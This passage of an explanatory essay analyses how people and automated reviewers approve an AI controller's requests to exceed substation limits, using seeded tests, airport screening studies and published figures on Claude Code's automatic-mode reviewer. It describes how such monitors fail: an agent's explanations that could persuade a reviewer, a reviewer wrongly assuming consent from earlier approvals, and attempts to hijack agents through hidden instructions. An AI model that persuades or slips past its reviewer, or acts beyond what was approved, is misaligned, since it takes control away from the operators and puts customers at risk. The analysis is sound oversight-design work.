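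Tests at a substation need further safeguards, because approving or refusing a request to exceed a limit normally has physical effects. The controller has to mark a seeded request internally as a test, so that approving it does not authorize exceeding the limit. A refusal or timeout must not start the fallback either, because that would cut off customers.

A control room should not replace a real request with a test, as the experiment with 1,053 testers did. The approver would refuse the test, and the real request would go unanswered until its deadline. The test has to be an additional request, and it should count towards the approver's request budget because it also takes up their time.

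The flaw in a test request should be in the AI's part, never in the sensor readings. If a test showed a running fan as stopped, an operator might reduce the load or send a technician. It is safer for the request to contradict true readings, for example by assuming that the oil is ten degrees cooler than the controller measured.

Approvers might also mistake a real request for a test. With five seeded requests and about two real unsafe ones a month, most requests that look dangerous will be tests. An approver who refuses a real unsafe request because they suspect a test has still given the right answer, but may then fail to warn the dialysis clinic that it is about to lose power. The screen should therefore show after every answer whether the request was real. Airport screeners have to examine the bag again once the projected item disappears, since the bag may also contain a real threat.

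If an approver responds to a test by phoning a technician for a thermometer reading, the administrator should end the test before anyone acts on it and record that the approver questioned the request. The controller should withdraw a test when a real request arrives or an alarm flood begins. Approvers may well perform worst during alarm floods, so the simulator has to cover them.

Staff must know that testing takes place, though not when. Chen and Howe told their participants about the extra images because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists. Hawaii's false missile alert began with an unannounced drill that an officer took for a real attack. The company should also explain how it will use the results. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, but a control room would run so few live tests per approver that the scores would mostly reflect luck.

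Projected threats test only the inspection of images, so Buser and colleagues advise airports to continue covert tests as well. Similarly, the company could use a substation transformer that is out of service for maintenance to test the whole chain, from the AI's request to the controller's enforcement of the limit.

### Having software review requests first

A separate program could examine each request before or instead of the approver. Claude Code's automatic mode does this for a programming agent. Its reviewer is a language model that receives the user's messages and the commands the agent proposes, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. The reviewer did worse when Anthropic's engineers included the agent's messages and the results of the agent's commands.

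In the two-stage review, a fast filter is told to block when in doubt, and a slower stage reconsiders whatever the filter flags. The filter alone missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. With both stages, wrong blocks fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%. If these rates applied to the earlier example of 1,000 overload requests, the filter alone would cause about 740*D* of harm where *U* = 1,000*D*, and both stages together about 1,700*D*. Where *U* = 5*D*, the filter alone would cause about 87*D* and both stages about 12*D*. A reviewer tuned for programmers' convenience could therefore be too lenient for a substation.

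In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, sometimes because the user had approved a similar action before. A reviewer of overloads might likewise treat approval for an overload on Tuesday as permission for another on Thursday.

The 17% comes from only 52 real actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. A reviewer's catch rate also depends heavily on the test set. Anthropic's reviewer caught 89% of the commands in the experiment with testers. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a comparison by outside researchers, found that the system it listed as Claude Code's automatic mode blocked the harmful command in only 3.9% of dangerous tasks. The system blocked the same share of their harmless counterparts, so it showed no ability to tell the two apart on these tasks. Another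 reviewer, CAPER, blocked 62.7% of the harmful commands and 2.0% of the harmless counterparts. Yan also cites a benchmark of deliberately ambiguous prompts, in which automated permission systems let through some actions that went too far.

An owner should therefore test a reviewer on overload requests before relying on it, and again after every software update. Software can answer thousands of test requests overnight, but requests that are nearly identical add little information. Anthropic reports that none of 720 attempts to hijack its agents through hidden instructions succeeded in automatic mode. The 3/*n* rule would put the highest plausible success rate at 0.4%. But these were ten repetitions of each of 72 scenarios. If repetitions of a scenario tend to turn out alike, it is safer to set *n* to 72, which raises the highest plausible rate to 4%.

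### Whether people catch what the machine misses

The experiment with 1,053 testers recorded what both the person and the automated reviewer did with the same dangerous commands.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The automated reviewer allowed 116 commands, and people refused six of these (5.2%), compared with 13.6% of all commands. If people and the reviewer had failed independently, people would have refused about 16 of the 116, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognise as dangerous. Together they stopped 943 commands, only six more than the reviewer alone.

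Safety calculations often assume that failures are independent. A report from the National Academies considers scanning each bag five times and declaring a threat if at least three scans are positive. If each scan detects 90% of threats and the scans fail independently, this would detect 99.14% of threats. But if the scanner cannot recognise a particular bomb, repeating the scan will not help. People can share failures too. Chen and Howe cite research in which a second searcher tended to miss the same rare targets as the first.

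Shared failures matter more when the approver is good. Suppose an approver catches 80% of unsafe requests and the reviewer catches 89%. If their errors were unrelated, both would miss 22 of every 1,000 unsafe requests. If the approver's catch rate instead fell on the requests the reviewer missed, by the same proportion as the testers' did, the approver would catch only about 30% of those requests, and both would miss 76 of every 1,000.

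Despite these results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Someone who spends ten minutes on one important change may catch far more than a tester answering a stream of prompts, although the experiment did not measure that kind of review.

### Three ways to combine them

| Arrangement | Who can grant a request | If the reviewer breaks down | Is refusal still the default? |
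|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer can only refuse | The approver, if the reviewer has not blocked it | The request fails, or goes to the approver marked "not reviewed" | Yes |
| The reviewer sorts | The reviewer for simple requests, the approver for the rest | Every request goes to the approver | Only for requests that reach the approver |
| The reviewer approves | The reviewer | The request fails, or goes to the approver | No, because a request can succeed without any person agreeing to it |

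Only the first arrangement keeps refusal as the default for every request, because the reviewer can refuse a request but can't approve one in a person's place. But it needs a way to correct wrong refusals. Claude Code never approves certain actions in automatic mode, so a user who wants one has to leave that mode or run the command themselves. In the substation, a duty engineer with a separate control could correct wrong refusals.

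This arrangement also makes the approver's task harder. If the reviewer catches 89% of the 10 unsafe requests in 1,000, only about one is left among the 987 or so requests that reach the approver. Because unsafe requests are now even rarer, the approver may assume that the software has already caught them. The screen should not display "passed review" before the approver has decided. Seeded requests also have to get past the reviewer to test the approver. The European Union has a similar rule for airports, where software that clears simple X-ray images by itself must not clear images containing projected threats.

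That software is an example of sorting because it sends suspicious or complex images to a screener. *Automation Reliability, Human–Machine System Performance, and Operator Compliance* (Huegli, 2021), a study of airport explosives detection, reports that whether such help improves detection depends on how reliable the software is and how well people do without it. In a substation, sorting is compatible with refusal by default if the software only ranks requests or adds warnings. If it also approves simple requests, the owner should limit those approvals to conditions that engineers have authorised in advance, and the controller should check the conditions with its own sensors.

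The next table compares the arrangements for the 1,000 requests. It assumes that the reviewer catches 89% of unsafe requests and blocks 0.4% of safe ones. These are Anthropic's figures for programming commands and come from two different test sets, so they only illustrate the choice between arrangements.

| Who decides | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused | Total harm if *U* = 1,000*D* | Total harm if *U* = 5*D* |
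|---|---|---|---|---|
| The approver alone | 2 | 99 | 2,100*D* | 109*D* |
| The reviewer alone | 1.1 | 4 | 1,100*D* | 10*D* |
| Both must agree, unrelated errors | 0.2 | 103 | 320*D* | 104*D* |
| Both must agree, shared errors | 0.8 | 103 | 870*D* | 106*D* |

Requiring both the approver and the reviewer to agree does the least harm when a mistake could burn down the substation, even if they share errors. When the protection limits the damage, the reviewer alone does far better, because the approver refuses so many safe requests. But this depends entirely on the reviewer's catch rate. If the reviewer performed as badly as the one in *Shall We Approve?*, using it alone would do about 9,600*D* of harm in the higher-stakes case, more than four times as much as using the approver alone.
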